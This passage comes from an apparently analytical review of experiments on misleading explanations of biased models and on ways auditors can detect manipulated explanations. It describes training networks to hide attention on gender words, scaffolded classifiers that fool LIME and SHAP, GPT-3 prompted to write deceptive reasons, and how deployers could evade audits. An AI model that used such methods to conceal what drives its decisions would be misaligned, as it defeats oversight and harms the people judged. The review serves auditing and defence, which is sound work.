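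The best defence of using students is that choosing software differs from deciding a case. When a state agency or county chooses a bail tool, the official responsible may know no more about bail than a law student does. Legal training doesn't teach people that an accurate surrogate can rely on different features than the model does, so more years of practice might not help. Still, an experienced official might ask for test results or call in a statistician, which the students couldn't do.

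### One question, asked once

The students had to answer yes or no and could not say that they needed more information. Someone who thought the rules looked acceptable but wanted a trial period first still had to choose. Saying yes also had no consequences for them, since nobody was going to use the model. But real approvals often end in a yes or no, and the written reasons gave the researchers some way to check what the answers meant.

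Approval is also only the first step towards harm. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that judges often override them. A court could deploy the biased bail model and then ignore much of its advice. The experiment doesn't measure whether courts would follow the model, although a deployer selling the software may only care about approval.

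Trust can also change with experience. *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing* (2025), a study based on interviews with legal experts, cites earlier research in which people made repeated legal decisions with AI advice, and their trust depended strongly on how accurate the advice was. Repeated use might not have exposed this model's bias, because a tool can be right often enough to keep its users' trust even if most of its errors affect one group.

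A more serious gap is that no group judged the model without an explanation. The experiment shows that students who saw a misleading explanation reached a different verdict from those who saw the model, but not how many would have approved the model knowing only that it was meant to help judges with bail decisions. If 80 percent would have approved it anyway, the misleading explanation didn't create their trust but left in place trust that an honest explanation would have removed. The outcome for an auditor is the same, but in that case a deployer could get about as much approval by withholding the explanation.

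The students probably did not misread the rules, which were in the same format as MUSE's. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues gave people different kinds of rule-based explanations of a model that diagnosed depression, and asked what they could infer about particular patients. Those who had MUSE's rules answered 94.5 percent of the questions correctly.

### A model designed to be rejected

The experimenters asked the students what a bail model must not use, built a model that used it, and then asked the same students whether they would deploy it. The students were almost certain to reject the model once they saw its real rules. Real products seldom discriminate so openly, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that risk assessment instruments don't use race or gender as inputs. If the model had discriminated through a proxy, more students might have approved it after reading its real rules, and the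 misleading explanation could then have changed fewer minds.

Lakkaraju and Bastani had good reason to choose an extreme case, because showing that an explanation misled people required a model that was clearly untrustworthy. If the students had disagreed about the model itself, a high approval rate for its explanation would have been hard to call a mistake. The extreme case therefore shows that the effect can occur, but gives a poor estimate of how large it would be for an ordinary product.

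The first-phase survey causes a separate problem. The students had already told the researchers that race and gender should be left out, so they probably looked for those two features in the rules. This could have lowered approval when they were present and raised it when they were absent. The paper doesn't report how much time passed between the phases. Students who had not taken the survey would have been a better test. However, a real deployer would hardly need a survey to learn that regulators object to race, and real regulators would also be looking for it.

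### Was it reasonable to trust the model?

The students who approved the model had seen rules based largely on criminal records and missed court dates. The paper leaves unclear whether they also saw the fidelity figures, which showed that the rules matched the model's decisions in about 98 percent of cases. They couldn't query the model or look at its decisions by race. Since they were asked to judge the model from the explanation, their approval seems fairly reasonable.

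The warning about correlation was correct but probably didn't help much. A statistician would understand that the model may not use the features in the explanation, but a law student could easily think the warning meant that missing a court date doesn't cause someone to commit a crime. A plainer warning would have said that the model might use race even though race appeared nowhere in the rules. Nobody knows how many students would still have said yes after reading that.

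The students had some reason for doubt. The misleading explanation treats certain defendants as riskier if they own no house and have no children, and home ownership in the United States differs a lot by race. A careful reader could have objected to those rules even if the rules had described the model perfectly. Yet nearly everyone who saw them approved the model, which suggests that most of the students were checking more for forbidden words than for unequal effects.

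The third premise requires only that the students approved a model they would otherwise have rejected, so it doesn't depend on whether their trust was reasonable. The remedy does, because training could help careless readers, but those who drew a sensible conclusion from bad evidence need better evidence.

### Letting participants question the model

The remaining 6 of the 47 students got a version of that better evidence from MUSE, which lets a user choose features and defines the groups using only those features. A student could therefore ask how the model treats defendants of different races and get separate rules for each race. After exploring the biased model this way, only 1 of the 6 trusted it.

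One of the six students in this group (16.7 percent) trusted the model, close to the 9.1 percent among those who saw the model itself. With only six students, the exact 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 64 percent. The difference from the 8 of 9 who trusted the model after seeing the most misleading explanation has a p-value of about 0.01, but the paper doesn't say whether students were randomly assigned to the group of six.

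The improvement probably came from what the students could see rather than from interactivity itself. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) found that interactive explanations produced the highest trust ratings when people used AI systems to decide on loans. The law students became distrustful because the tool let them split defendants by race. A deployer who controlled the tool could remove race from the conditions it may use, as Lakkaraju and Bastani did for their misleading explanations. The students could then have asked about every feature except race, the one that mattered. The result is therefore more encouraging for an auditor who runs the tool herself.

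### Later work with lawyers and judges

No one appears to have published a replication of the bail experiment, and no later study seems to have tested misleading explanations of a biased model on practising lawyers or judges. The closest later study is *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026), which used a model that predicts that every Black man who takes the bar exam will fail and everyone else will pass, but its participants were not legal professionals.

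Other research on the legal profession addresses different questions. *AI-Curiosity on the Bench* reports on focus groups with 12 British judges, 5 of them from the Supreme Court, about how they see AI in their work. *Multi-study examination of criminal-legal professionals' use of risk assessments in pretrial decision-making* describes a survey of 146 Americans who work in criminal justice, about 12 of them judges. The survey used invented cases to test whether factors such as the presence of a defence lawyer affect decisions to release people, not whether an explanation can mislead. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that there are substantial gaps in knowledge about how judges respond to AI advice.

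Judges are hard to recruit, but researchers have done it. Parton, D'Ovidio and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and renegotiation of commercial lease contracts affected by pandemic-related contingencies*, persuaded 30 Italian judges to decide 557 invented disputes for a tool that proposes rent reductions after Covid-19 closures. A useful replication of the bail experiment would need more judges than that, though not many more. Suppose 30 percent of judges would approve the biased model after reading its rules, and 70 percent after reading the misleading explanation. This difference is about half the one found among the students. Two groups of about 28 judges would then have roughly an 80 percent chance of showing a significant difference.

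## Other experiments on explanations and trust in biased models

The bail experiment tested misleading explanations on a few dozen law students. Other researchers have tested more people, other kinds of explanation and, in one case, working professionals. Some built explanations to hide a bias. Others found that people followed a biased model even when its explanation was accurate, so a deployer may not need to manipulate the explanation.

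### Highlighting that avoids gender

Many networks that process text use attention, a set of weights that determine how much each word contributes to the result. Software can highlight the words with the largest weights. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) trained networks to use chosen words without those words being highlighted.

One of their networks predicted from short biographies whether a person was a surgeon or another kind of physician. More than 80 percent of the surgeons in the data were men. The researchers strengthened this pattern by keeping only a tenth of the female surgeons and male physicians. The network then got 96.4 percent of the occupations right, compared with 93.3 percent for a network that was not given words such as "she" and "Mr."

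To hide the gender words, they added a penalty to the network's training objective:

$$-\lambda\log(1-a).$$

Here $a$ is the total attention on the gender words and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is about $0.69\lambda$ when half the attention is on those words, and it approaches zero as the attention does. Training with the penalty cut the attention on gender words from 50.3 percent to less than 0.1 percent, while accuracy stayed at 96.4 percent. If the network had stopped using gender, its accuracy should have dropped to about 93.3 percent.

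The trick works because this kind of network mixes information from neighbouring words before it applies the attention weights. The highlighted word "practices" can therefore carry the information that the sentence began with "Ms." In a related task, identifying a person's gender, Pruthi and colleagues set the attention on all gender words to zero after training. The network was still right more than 99 percent of the time.

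They then showed the occupation predictions to three graduate students who knew nothing about the project. Each student judged 50 predictions with the original highlighting and 50 with the manipulated highlighting. The students thought gender had influenced 66 percent of the predictions in the first set and none in the second. They also rated how well the highlighting captured what drove the predictions, on a scale from 1 to 4. The original highlighting averaged 3.00 and the manipulated highlighting 2.67.

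Three people are too few to show how common this reaction would be. The question also made the result likely, because students could answer only that they suspected gender had an influence or that they had "no reason to suspect" it did. Someone who sees no highlighted gender words can truthfully choose the second answer without believing that the network ignores gender.

The students' answers may describe what they saw in the highlighting more than what they believed about the network. In a third set of 50 predictions, the highlighting came from another group's method and usually fell on a single uninformative word. The students gave this highlighting the lowest possible score, 1.00, so they clearly didn't believe it captured the network's reasons. Yet they reported no influence of gender on any of the predictions.

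### True information that doesn't help

In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani tested explanations that contained nothing false. The participants were 83 crowdworkers, people who do short paid tasks online. The model predicted that every Black man who took the bar exam would fail and that everyone else would pass.

Each participant reviewed eight candidates and judged whether they would pass. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three displays:

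- The basic display, which 28 people saw, contained the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and the name of the prestigious university where computer scientists had developed the model.
- The second display, which 27 people saw, added statistics about the model's accuracy.
- The full display, which 28 people saw, also added charts of how the candidate compared with others and short profiles of three similar candidates.

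The researchers chose these facts to make the model look good. Its accuracy was 93.7 percent, but predicting that every candidate would pass would have been right 94.8 percent of the time. The profiles of similar candidates showed their real exam results instead of the model's predictions, which helped hide that the model predicted that every Black man would fail.

People who saw the full display agreed with the model 82.6 percent of the time, compared with 69.5 percent for the others. When the model was wrong, they followed it 89.3 percent of the time, compared with 75.3 percent for the others. Their average trust score was 25.3, compared with 16.8 for people who saw the basic display. The average for the second display was 20.1, which did not differ significantly from either of these scores.

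The bail experiment had no group without an explanation, but the group that saw the basic display comes close to being one. These people agreed with most of the predictions while knowing almost nothing about the model, so some of their trust must have come from something else, perhaps the university's name or their own view of the candidates. The extra information added to that trust.

However, an increase in agreement doesn't prove that more people accepted this model's discriminatory predictions. Someone who expects every candidate to pass will agree with the model about everyone except the Black men.

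The fairness questions address this more directly, but their results are weaker. The displays did not significantly change people's ratings of gender bias, bias in general or ethics. On fairness across race, the average rating was 3.9 out of 7 for the basic display and 4.8 for each of the other two (p = 0.035). If the four questions were independent and the displays had no effect, there would still be about a 19 percent chance of at least one p-value below 0.05. The experiment is good evidence that irrelevant facts can increase trust, but only weak evidence that they make a racist model look fair.

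The written comments are consistent with the answers to the race question. Of the 28 people who saw the basic display, 12 mentioned a problem with race or gender, a larger share than in the other groups. Nobody in any group worked out the model's rule. One law student called the model unfair because test scores, grades and law school rankings can't capture a whole person. The model used none of these, but they appeared in the candidates' profiles, so it was natural to assume it used them.

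### Clinicians and a visible fault

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment in which the explanations revealed the model's fault. Jabbour and colleagues tested 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The participants read about real patients with respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and decided whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. For some patients, they also saw an AI model's rating of how likely each disease was.

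The researchers trained some of the models to be biased. One rated pneumonia as very likely whenever a patient was 80 or older. Doctors can legitimately consider age, but this model relied on it so heavily that it gave bad advice.

Participants came from 13 American states. According to The Hospitalist, Jabbour and colleagues randomly assigned 226 of them to see explanations with the predictions and 231 to see predictions alone. The explanations were heat maps that coloured the parts of the X-ray the model had used most. For the model that relied on age, the coloured areas included bones, whose density changes with age, instead of the lungs.

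Without AI, the clinicians got 73.0 percent of the diagnoses right. The table gives the changes from that baseline in percentage points, as McKnight's Senior Living reported them.

| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased models harmed clinicians' performance much more than the ordinary models helped it. Heat maps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased models, and this improvement was not statistically significant. They added about 1.5 points with the ordinary models, so they helped clinicians only slightly more when the model was biased.

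One reason may be that the clinicians weren't looking for a fault. Nearly 67 percent of them did not know that a model could be systematically biased, according to Healthcare Dive. The bias was also harder to spot in a heat map than in the law students' materials, where a rule contained the words "African American". A clinician had to notice the coloured bones, realise that they revealed the patient's age, and conclude that the model was using age to predict pneumonia.

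Whether people notice a bias may therefore depend on how plainly the explanation states it. If so, a deployer could give an accurate explanation in a form that few people can interpret, and get some of the benefit of a misleading one. But Jabbour and colleagues measured diagnoses, not decisions to approve a model. A hospital committee with time to study the heat maps might have rejected the same model.

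### Seeing the bias and following it anyway

Crowdworkers in another experiment noticed that a model was unfair and still made more biased decisions. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) asked 350 people to predict which applicants for small loans would repay on time. The applicants came from real loan records, but the researchers invented their genders and colleges.

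They assigned the genders so that two in five women and three in five men had repaid on time. One type of model used gender directly, and the other used the applicant's college, which could act as a proxy for gender because some colleges admitted only women. In each round of ten applicants, the model predicted that three of the five men and two of the five women would repay.

Some participants saw only these predictions. Others also saw a bar chart of how much each feature had pushed the prediction towards "complete" or "late", so they could see when gender counted against a woman.

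When the model used gender, people who saw the charts were more likely to rate it unfair. Yet they accepted fewer women than people who saw no charts did, and about as many men. When the model used the college, the charts again led people to accept fewer women, but did not make the model seem less fair.

After participants had judged ten applicants, Goyal and colleagues told them that the model accepted women at a much lower rate than men. Some participants whose model used the college also learned which colleges were associated with women. Everyone then judged ten more applicants. The table summarises the significant effects. For the model that used the college, the disclosure rows describe people who received both disclosures. Parity is the acceptance rate for women divided by the rate for men.

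| Comparison | Gender: unfairness noticed | Gender: parity | College: unfairness noticed | College: parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charts added | More | Worse | No change | Worse |
| Disclosure added, no charts | No change | No change | More | No change |
| Disclosure added, with charts | No change | No change | More | Better |
| Charts and disclosure, compared with neither | More | No change | More | No change |

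In the last row, disclosure seems to have undone some of the harm that the charts caused, but participants who had both charts and disclosure didn't make significantly fairer decisions than those who had neither. More transparency may therefore not solve the problem. Even so, participants in every condition made fairer decisions than the model would have made alone.

The participants' comments help explain how the charts affected them. Without charts, participants used their own opinions of the colleges, and one had never heard of Kenyon College. With charts, some adopted the model's assessment of them and wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college". After learning about the bias, one participant still reasoned that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

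That comment is partly true, because the women in this dataset had repaid less often. The charts slightly improved the participants' accuracy, as expected, since the invented outcomes favoured men. But American law forbids lenders to use gender in this way even when it predicts repayment, so better accuracy would not excuse the decisions.

The researchers also cite an earlier experiment by Wang and colleagues in which explanations led people to make less fair decisions, even after they could no longer see the model's predictions. A more encouraging experiment they cite, by Dodge and colleagues, found that explanations based on similar cases helped people notice when a model treated those cases differently. Correll and colleagues also showed people similar cases, but replaced the model's predictions with real exam results, so people could not compare how the model treated each case.

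Participants in the bail experiment judged the whole model once, whereas those in Goyal and colleagues' study made many decisions about individual applicants. This difference may matter a lot, because a person can reject a model in principle and still be influenced by its advice about a particular applicant. An honest explanation might therefore lead a regulator to ban a model but do little to protect people if the model is already in use.

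### Overriding the model for the wrong cases

Explanations that mention gender can also make people distrust a model's good advice. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024) studied people who used AI recommendations to predict occupations from short biographies. The explanations highlighted words that had influenced each recommendation. Which words were highlighted affected how fair people thought the AI was, and these judgments were related to how often they followed it.

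Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?* reports that people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override a recommendation when the explanation highlighted gender than when it highlighted job-relevant words. But these overrides were no more accurate than the others. People seem to have treated a highlighted "she" as a sign that the recommendation was wrong, although a network can use gender and still name the right occupation.

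Schoeffer and colleagues say that when the highlighted words seemed relevant to the task, people relied on the AI in a way that reinforced errors matching gender stereotypes. For example, if an AI wrongly calls a female surgeon a physician and highlights "medicine", a reader has no obvious reason to object. Pruthi and colleagues' method trains models to produce this sort of highlighting, so a deployer could use it to discourage people from overriding the AI.

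The effect on overrides would probably be modest. A difference of 4.5 points is far smaller than the effect of removing race and gender from the explanation in the bail experiment. Some of the gap must come from the tasks, because a law student who sees that a bail model uses race has a good reason to reject the model outright, while someone predicting an occupation has to decide whether one recommendation is correct.

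### Reasons written by language models

Language models can explain their decisions in ordinary sentences that may contain invented facts. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, tested how much more convincing such explanations make a wrong answer. They recruited 1,192 Americans online and showed each 20 statements, either news headlines or trivia. People rated each statement from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), received feedback from an AI system, and could then change their rating.

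On average, half of the feedback was deceptive. Some participants saw only the label "true" or "false", while others also saw a reason written by GPT-3, an early large language model. The researchers generated deceptive reasons by having the model complete sentences such as "This is TRUE because..." for false headlines. One such reason supported a false headline about Planned Parenthood, an American provider of reproductive healthcare, by describing a nationwide bus tour.

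A wrong label alone changed people's beliefs a good deal. Adding a deceptive reason increased belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points on the five-point scale and reduced belief in true ones by a further 0.72. A bad explanation can therefore make people more confident in a wrong answer, which comes close to supporting the third premise. MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) describes a later publication based on nearly 600 participants, apparently those who had rated headlines.

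Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones, but this may be partly an artefact of measuring persuasion by how far people moved their ratings. Someone who rates a true headline 4.5 out of 5 can move only half a point towards "definitely true" but 3.5 points towards "definitely false". If people start out roughly right, deceptive feedback has more room to change their ratings. Comparing deceptive labels with and without reasons avoids this problem, because both push ratings in the same direction.

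The trivia results also warrant some caution, because one published example has its labels reversed. It treats "The black box in a plane is black" as true and the explanation that flight recorders are bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are bright orange. The main results don't depend on this item.

People were less easily fooled when a reason had no logical connection to the claim. They rated false headlines about 0.35 points lower with such reasons than with logically valid ones. The difference was not significant for true headlines. The researchers conclude that training in logic could help people resist deceptive explanations.

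This advice would not help much against omission, where a language model gives acceptable reasons but leaves out a feature that affected its decision. Suppose a language model screens job applications and rejects women more often than equally qualified men. Each rejected woman gets a letter that gives too little senior experience as the reason. This reason is relevant to the job and may be true of every one of them, but men with the same experience got interviews. A reader who checks the logic of each letter will find nothing wrong.

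Danry and colleagues instructed GPT-3 to defend wrong answers, whereas a company might use the screening model in good faith and believe the reasons it produces. An auditor can expose an invented bus tour by looking up the facts, but can discover the missing reason in the job example only by comparing applicants. The headline experiment doesn't measure how people respond to that kind of incomplete reason.

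### Explanations that failed to persuade

Invented reasons don't always make people follow an AI. In *My, my, how can I resist you?* (2023), Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked 80 people to guess whether old Eurovision Song Contest entries had finished first or last. Participants could read the lyrics and hear 20 seconds of each song. After judging ten songs, they saw the predictions of a supposed AI system and could change their answers.

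The system was fake and exactly 50 percent accurate. Half the participants saw only its predictions, while the other half also saw what the researchers call bogus explanations, which sound plausible but have nothing to do with how the system works. The researchers made these by picking a random line from each song and asking ChatGPT to explain why that line made the song a winner or a loser.

Only 7 of the 40 people who saw bogus explanations switched to the system's answer at least once, compared with 10 of the 40 who saw none. Persuasive explanations would be expected to have the opposite effect, but the difference could easily be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.59). When the system disagreed with them, people in both groups switched only about 8 percent of the time.

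The groups also differed before anyone saw an explanation. The people who later received explanations spent longer on their first answers and got 70 percent of them right, compared with 63 percent in the other group. The explanation group may have been more confident and so had less reason to switch.

Spillner and colleagues suggest that people became attached to their answers because they had to commit to them first. That can't be the whole explanation, since Danry and colleagues' participants also gave a rating first and readily changed their minds. People may trust their judgment of a song they have just heard more than their memory of the news.

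The group with explanations switched no more often, but it reported somewhat higher trust in the system. On a scale from −2 to 2, its median score was −0.22, compared with −0.55 for the other group. Only 31 people answered these questions, and the researchers found no statistically significant differences. Still, the mismatch is a reason for caution with experiments that only ask people whether they trust a model, such as the bail experiment.

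Participants in the Bremen experiment resisted the system's predictions but didn't detect that the explanations were bogus. The researchers had told them that the system used only the artist's name, the country and the lyrics, yet nobody pointed out that some explanations praised the singer's delivery, which the system couldn't have known about.

### Does knowledge protect people?

Of these experiments, only the one by Jabbour and colleagues tested practising professionals with a biased model. Clinical training didn't prevent a large loss of accuracy, but the experiment had no comparison group of laypeople, so we can't tell whether training helped at all. Correll, Goyal, Danry and Spillner and their colleagues tested members of the public, and their results may not carry over to regulators or lawyers.

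In Danry and colleagues' experiment, people who said they knew more about a headline's topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after reading a deceptive explanation. Participants rated their own knowledge, so this result may reflect overconfidence more than real expertise. Scores on a test of whether people stop to question their first intuition did not predict who would resist the deceptive explanations.

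In a pilot study of about 58 people, *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making* (2021) similarly found that those with more knowledge and experience of AI tended to rate an automated decision process and its explanations as fairer and more trustworthy. People who understand such systems may have good reasons to trust some of them, and a correlation in a small pilot can't show that knowledge made anyone more gullible.

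Experts may also gain little from some explanations even when the model is sound. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 percent when they saw an AI model's predictions. Adding a map of the areas that influenced the model raised accuracy to 88.5 percent, which was not a significant further improvement.

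Knowing about a proxy may not be enough either. One of Goyal and colleagues' participants suspected that Bryn Mawr was a women's college and worried that the model might be discriminating, but didn't know how to tell from the charts whether it was.

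## Detecting a manipulated explanation

Few people in these experiments spotted a hidden bias by reading an explanation, so auditors need technical checks. Computer scientists have proposed several, and most of their papers report success. But they mainly tested the checks on models whose decisions depend only on race or gender, which are the easiest to catch.

### Querying more realistic cases

A scaffolded classifier hides its bias only while its detector can distinguish an explainer's artificial inputs from real people's data. If the artificial inputs look real, the detector sends them to the biased model, and the explanation describes that model.

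*Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception* gives an example using house prices. To explain a prediction about a large house, SHAP hides the price and fills in prices from its background sample, many of them low. A deployer can easily recognise a large house with a very low price as artificial. A program that has learned how price depends on size would fill in high prices instead.

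In *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception*, Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja built programs called data generators into LIME and SHAP, an approach sometimes called focused sampling. To use it, the auditor needs training data from the same source as the model's. The researchers repeated the attacks of Slack and colleagues and let the deployer train his detector with the same generators, which made the test harder for the modified methods to pass.

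The best generator, based on random decision trees, made LIME much harder to fool on COMPAS and German Credit but not on Communities and Crime. Many features in that dataset are shares of a population that must add up to one. The generators probably don't follow such strict rules, while the deployer's detector can learn them. SHAP improved less than LIME, perhaps because it still mixes a person's real values with generated ones, which produces some odd combinations. IME, a slower method that also estimates Shapley values, was already hard to fool because it fills gaps with values from real cases.

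In theory, conditional SHAP removes the detector's cue because it draws the missing values from people who resemble the one it is explaining. But it needs a separate distribution for every possible group of known features. Knockoffs, which are synthetic copies of the features, take less computation because one set made in advance works for every group. They are built so that swapping any of them with the originals leaves the overall pattern of the data unchanged. However, each knockoff depends on all of a person's real values, including those SHAP should treat as unknown, so the attributions tend to be too small.

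If the artificial cases followed the same distribution as the real ones, no detector could tell them apart better than chance. In practice, the outcome depends on whether the auditor's generator is better than the deployer's detector, and the deployer usually has more data than the auditor.

### Credit for a feature the model ignores

Realistic sampling can also make a model appear to use a feature it ignores. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) gives an example with two correlated features, only one of which the model uses. For a bail model, suppose the output is 1 for defendants with prior arrests and 0 for everyone else. Half of the defendants have prior arrests, half have race coded 1, and the two features match for 90 percent of defendants.

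Suppose a defendant has a 1 for both race and arrests. When neither feature is known, the expected output is 0.5. Adding her race first raises it to 0.9, a gain of 0.4, but adding her race after her arrests changes nothing. Conditional SHAP averages these two gains to give race 0.2, which leaves 0.3 for arrests. Marginal SHAP correctly gives race 0 and arrests 0.5.

The conditional result does not prove that the model used race, but it is a useful warning for an auditor who wants to know whether arrests acted as a proxy for race. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* argues for realistic sampling because unrealistic cases can hide a model's implicit dependence on sensitive attributes.

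Specialists disagree about whether the marginal or the conditional version should be the default. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the marginal version for almost every purpose. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional version for risk management, because the marginal one tests the model on combinations of feature values that never occur.

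Those combinations are useful to an auditor who wants to clear a model of using race. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* proves that a small total SHAP value justifies removing a feature if the calculation covers every combination of the features' possible values, including unrealistic ones. But a scaffolded classifier can detect queries that use the unrealistic combinations, and an auditor who avoids them to escape the trick loses this guarantee.

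### Catching a model that changes its behaviour

Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, keep the artificial cases and use them to detect manipulation. A scaffolded model applies a different rule to these cases, so its outputs for them should often differ from its outputs for similar real people.

The auditor needs a set of realistic cases that she has collected herself, and the model's yes-or-no answer to each. She doesn't need the model's probabilities or any access to its internals. For each new case, the program finds the most similar cases in her set. It then calculates the typical distance $d_{\text{same}}$ to those that got the same answer and $d_{\text{other}}$ to those that got the other answer. The score is

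$$\frac{d_{\text{other}}}{d_{\text{same}}+d_{\text{other}}}.$$

If the neighbours with the same answer are at distance 1 and the others are at distance 3, the score is 0.75. If the distances are reversed, the score is 0.25, which suggests that the answer is out of place. Carmichael and Scheirer call this conditional anomaly detection because it looks for answers that are unusual for that kind of case.

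The program scores a batch of real cases and a batch of altered copies generated by LIME or SHAP, then measures how much lower the copies score. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the program reports an attack. The table gives the differences for models with and without a scaffold that uses one decoy.

| Dataset | LIME, no scaffold | LIME, scaffold | SHAP, no scaffold | SHAP, scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
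| COMPAS | 0.11 | 0.30 | −0.02 | 0.20 |
| German Credit | 0.07 | 0.18 | −0.05 | 0.12 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.13 |

For SHAP, any threshold from 0.00 to 0.12 caught every attack without a false alarm, but for LIME, only thresholds from 0.11 to 0.12 did. That range is too narrow to rely on, especially since Carmichael and Scheirer found it in the same experiments they used to report success. LIME's copies are so unlike real people that even a model without a scaffold seems to give strange predictions for some of them.

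The models without a scaffold were also unusually simple, each following a single rule. An ordinary lending model might give different answers to two similar applicants for good reasons, which would raise its score and could lead to a false accusation.

A second program deletes the altered copies with suspicious answers and generates new ones until LIME or SHAP has enough. On COMPAS, this put race back among the most important features. The method's scoring hardly got worse when Carmichael and Scheirer gave it only 10 percent of the COMPAS cases.

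They did not test a deployer who uses the scaffold only some of the time. They also warn that thousands of odd queries could alert the deployer, and advise auditors to send them slowly. A deployer could also evade the test by choosing an innocent rule that usually agrees with the biased one. The invented decoys in these experiments had nothing to do with race, so the two rules often contradicted each other. A good proxy for race would produce fewer contradictions.

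### Scoring the explanation

Another approach is to test whether the features in an explanation predict the model's decisions. Older metrics, such as PGI and PGU, do this by altering the input. PGI changes the features the explanation lists as important and measures how much the output changes. A larger change indicates a better explanation. PGU changes the unimportant features, so a smaller change is better. Both use artificial inputs, so a scaffolded classifier can fool them the same way it fools LIME.

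Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, test a metric called AXE that uses only real cases. They first proposed it in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025). The auditor needs a dataset, the model's decisions on it and an explanation for each case. AXE then works in four steps:

1. Take the $n$ most important features in one person's explanation.
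2. Find the $k$ people who are most similar to her on those features alone.
3. Predict the model's decision about her from its decisions about them.
4. Repeat this for everyone and report the share of correct predictions.

If a bail model's decisions depend only on race, an explanation based on race will score close to 1, because people of the same race all get the same decision. An explanation based on a decoy feature will score much lower.

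Rawal and colleagues rebuilt ten scaffolded classifiers from the 2020 study and wrote competing explanations for each, naming either the sensitive feature or a decoy as the only important feature. AXE ranked the correct explanation higher in all ten cases, while PGI failed in three and PGU in seven. For the German Credit model built to fool LIME, changing gender moved the output by 0.032 on average, compared with 0.148 for the decoy, so PGI ranked the false explanation higher. AXE scored the true explanation 1.000 and the false one 0.680.

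Some of AXE's scores are puzzling. On COMPAS, a decoy unrelated to race should predict a race-based decision only about half the time, yet it scored around 0.74. The paper doesn't explain why, though the correct explanation still scores much higher.

The claim of a "100% success rate" at detecting fairwashing needs qualification. Rawal and colleagues wrote the correct explanation themselves and used AXE to compare it with a false one. A real auditor might have only the false one, and she could not tell from its score of 0.74 that a better explanation existed. She would have to think of testing race herself. AXE would then be measuring how well race predicts the decisions, which she could check directly without any explanation.

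A weaker bias would be harder to find. Suppose a bank approves 70 percent of white applicants and 60 percent of Black applicants. Knowing an applicant's race doesn't improve the best guess, which is "approved" for both groups. An explanation based only on race would score about as badly as one based on an irrelevant feature, even if race caused the whole difference in approval rates.

AXE can't always determine when a model uses protected attributes, although Rawal and colleagues say it can. In Lakkaraju and Bastani's two-feature example, the permitted feature always equals the prohibited one, so AXE must give both explanations the same score. Only unrealistic cases, where the two features differ, could distinguish the explanations, and AXE deliberately ignores such cases.

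### Comparing a surrogate's errors across groups

AXE and the anomaly detector test the kind of explanation LIME and SHAP produce. A fairwashed surrogate is instead a simple model, and its mistakes can reveal the manipulation. The bank's surrogate described earlier approved 50 of the 80 minority applicants the model refused and otherwise matched the model's decisions. Its fidelity was 95 percent overall but only 50 percent among minority applicants.

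*Washing The Unwashable* (Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, 2022) turns this idea into a test called FRAUD-Detect. The auditor needs a set of people, their groups, the decisions they received, and the ability to query the surrogate. She doesn't have to query the black box, because people who complain can supply the decisions they received.

For each group, the test calculates $t$, the share of the model's approvals that the surrogate also approves, and $f$, the share of the model's refusals that the surrogate approves. In the bank example, $t$ is 1 in both groups, but $f$ is 0 for the majority and 0.625 for the minority. The test measures the difference between the groups' rates with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the rates are identical, and flags the surrogate if the divergence exceeds a threshold.

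### What the impossibility result means

The threshold can't be zero, because surrogates built in good faith also have errors. Shamsabadi and colleagues claim that eliminating fairwashing is impossible if the black box violates demographic parity. They count any surrogate with a smaller demographic parity gap than the model's as fairwashed, even if nobody intended it.

Their argument is easiest to follow when $t$ and $f$ are the same in both groups. If the model approves a share $p$ of a group, the surrogate approves

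$$tp+f(1-p)=f+(t-f)\,p.$$

Subtracting one group's rate from the other's cancels the first $f$, so

$$\text{surrogate's gap}=(t-f)\times\text{model's gap}.$$

With $t=0.95$ and $f=0.05$, a gap of 0.20 becomes 0.18, so random errors have made the model look slightly fairer even though nobody has tampered with this surrogate.

The result needs more conditions than the theorem states. A surrogate with perfect fidelity keeps the model's whole gap in approval rates, and the two-feature example shows that such a surrogate can exist for the cases that occur. An imperfect surrogate can keep the gap too. Suppose that in each group it approves one person the model refuses and refuses one person the model approves. Neither group's approval rate changes. The theorem shows that a smaller gap is not enough to prove dishonesty, but it doesn't show that every explanation of an unfair model must make the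 model look fairer, or that detection is impossible.

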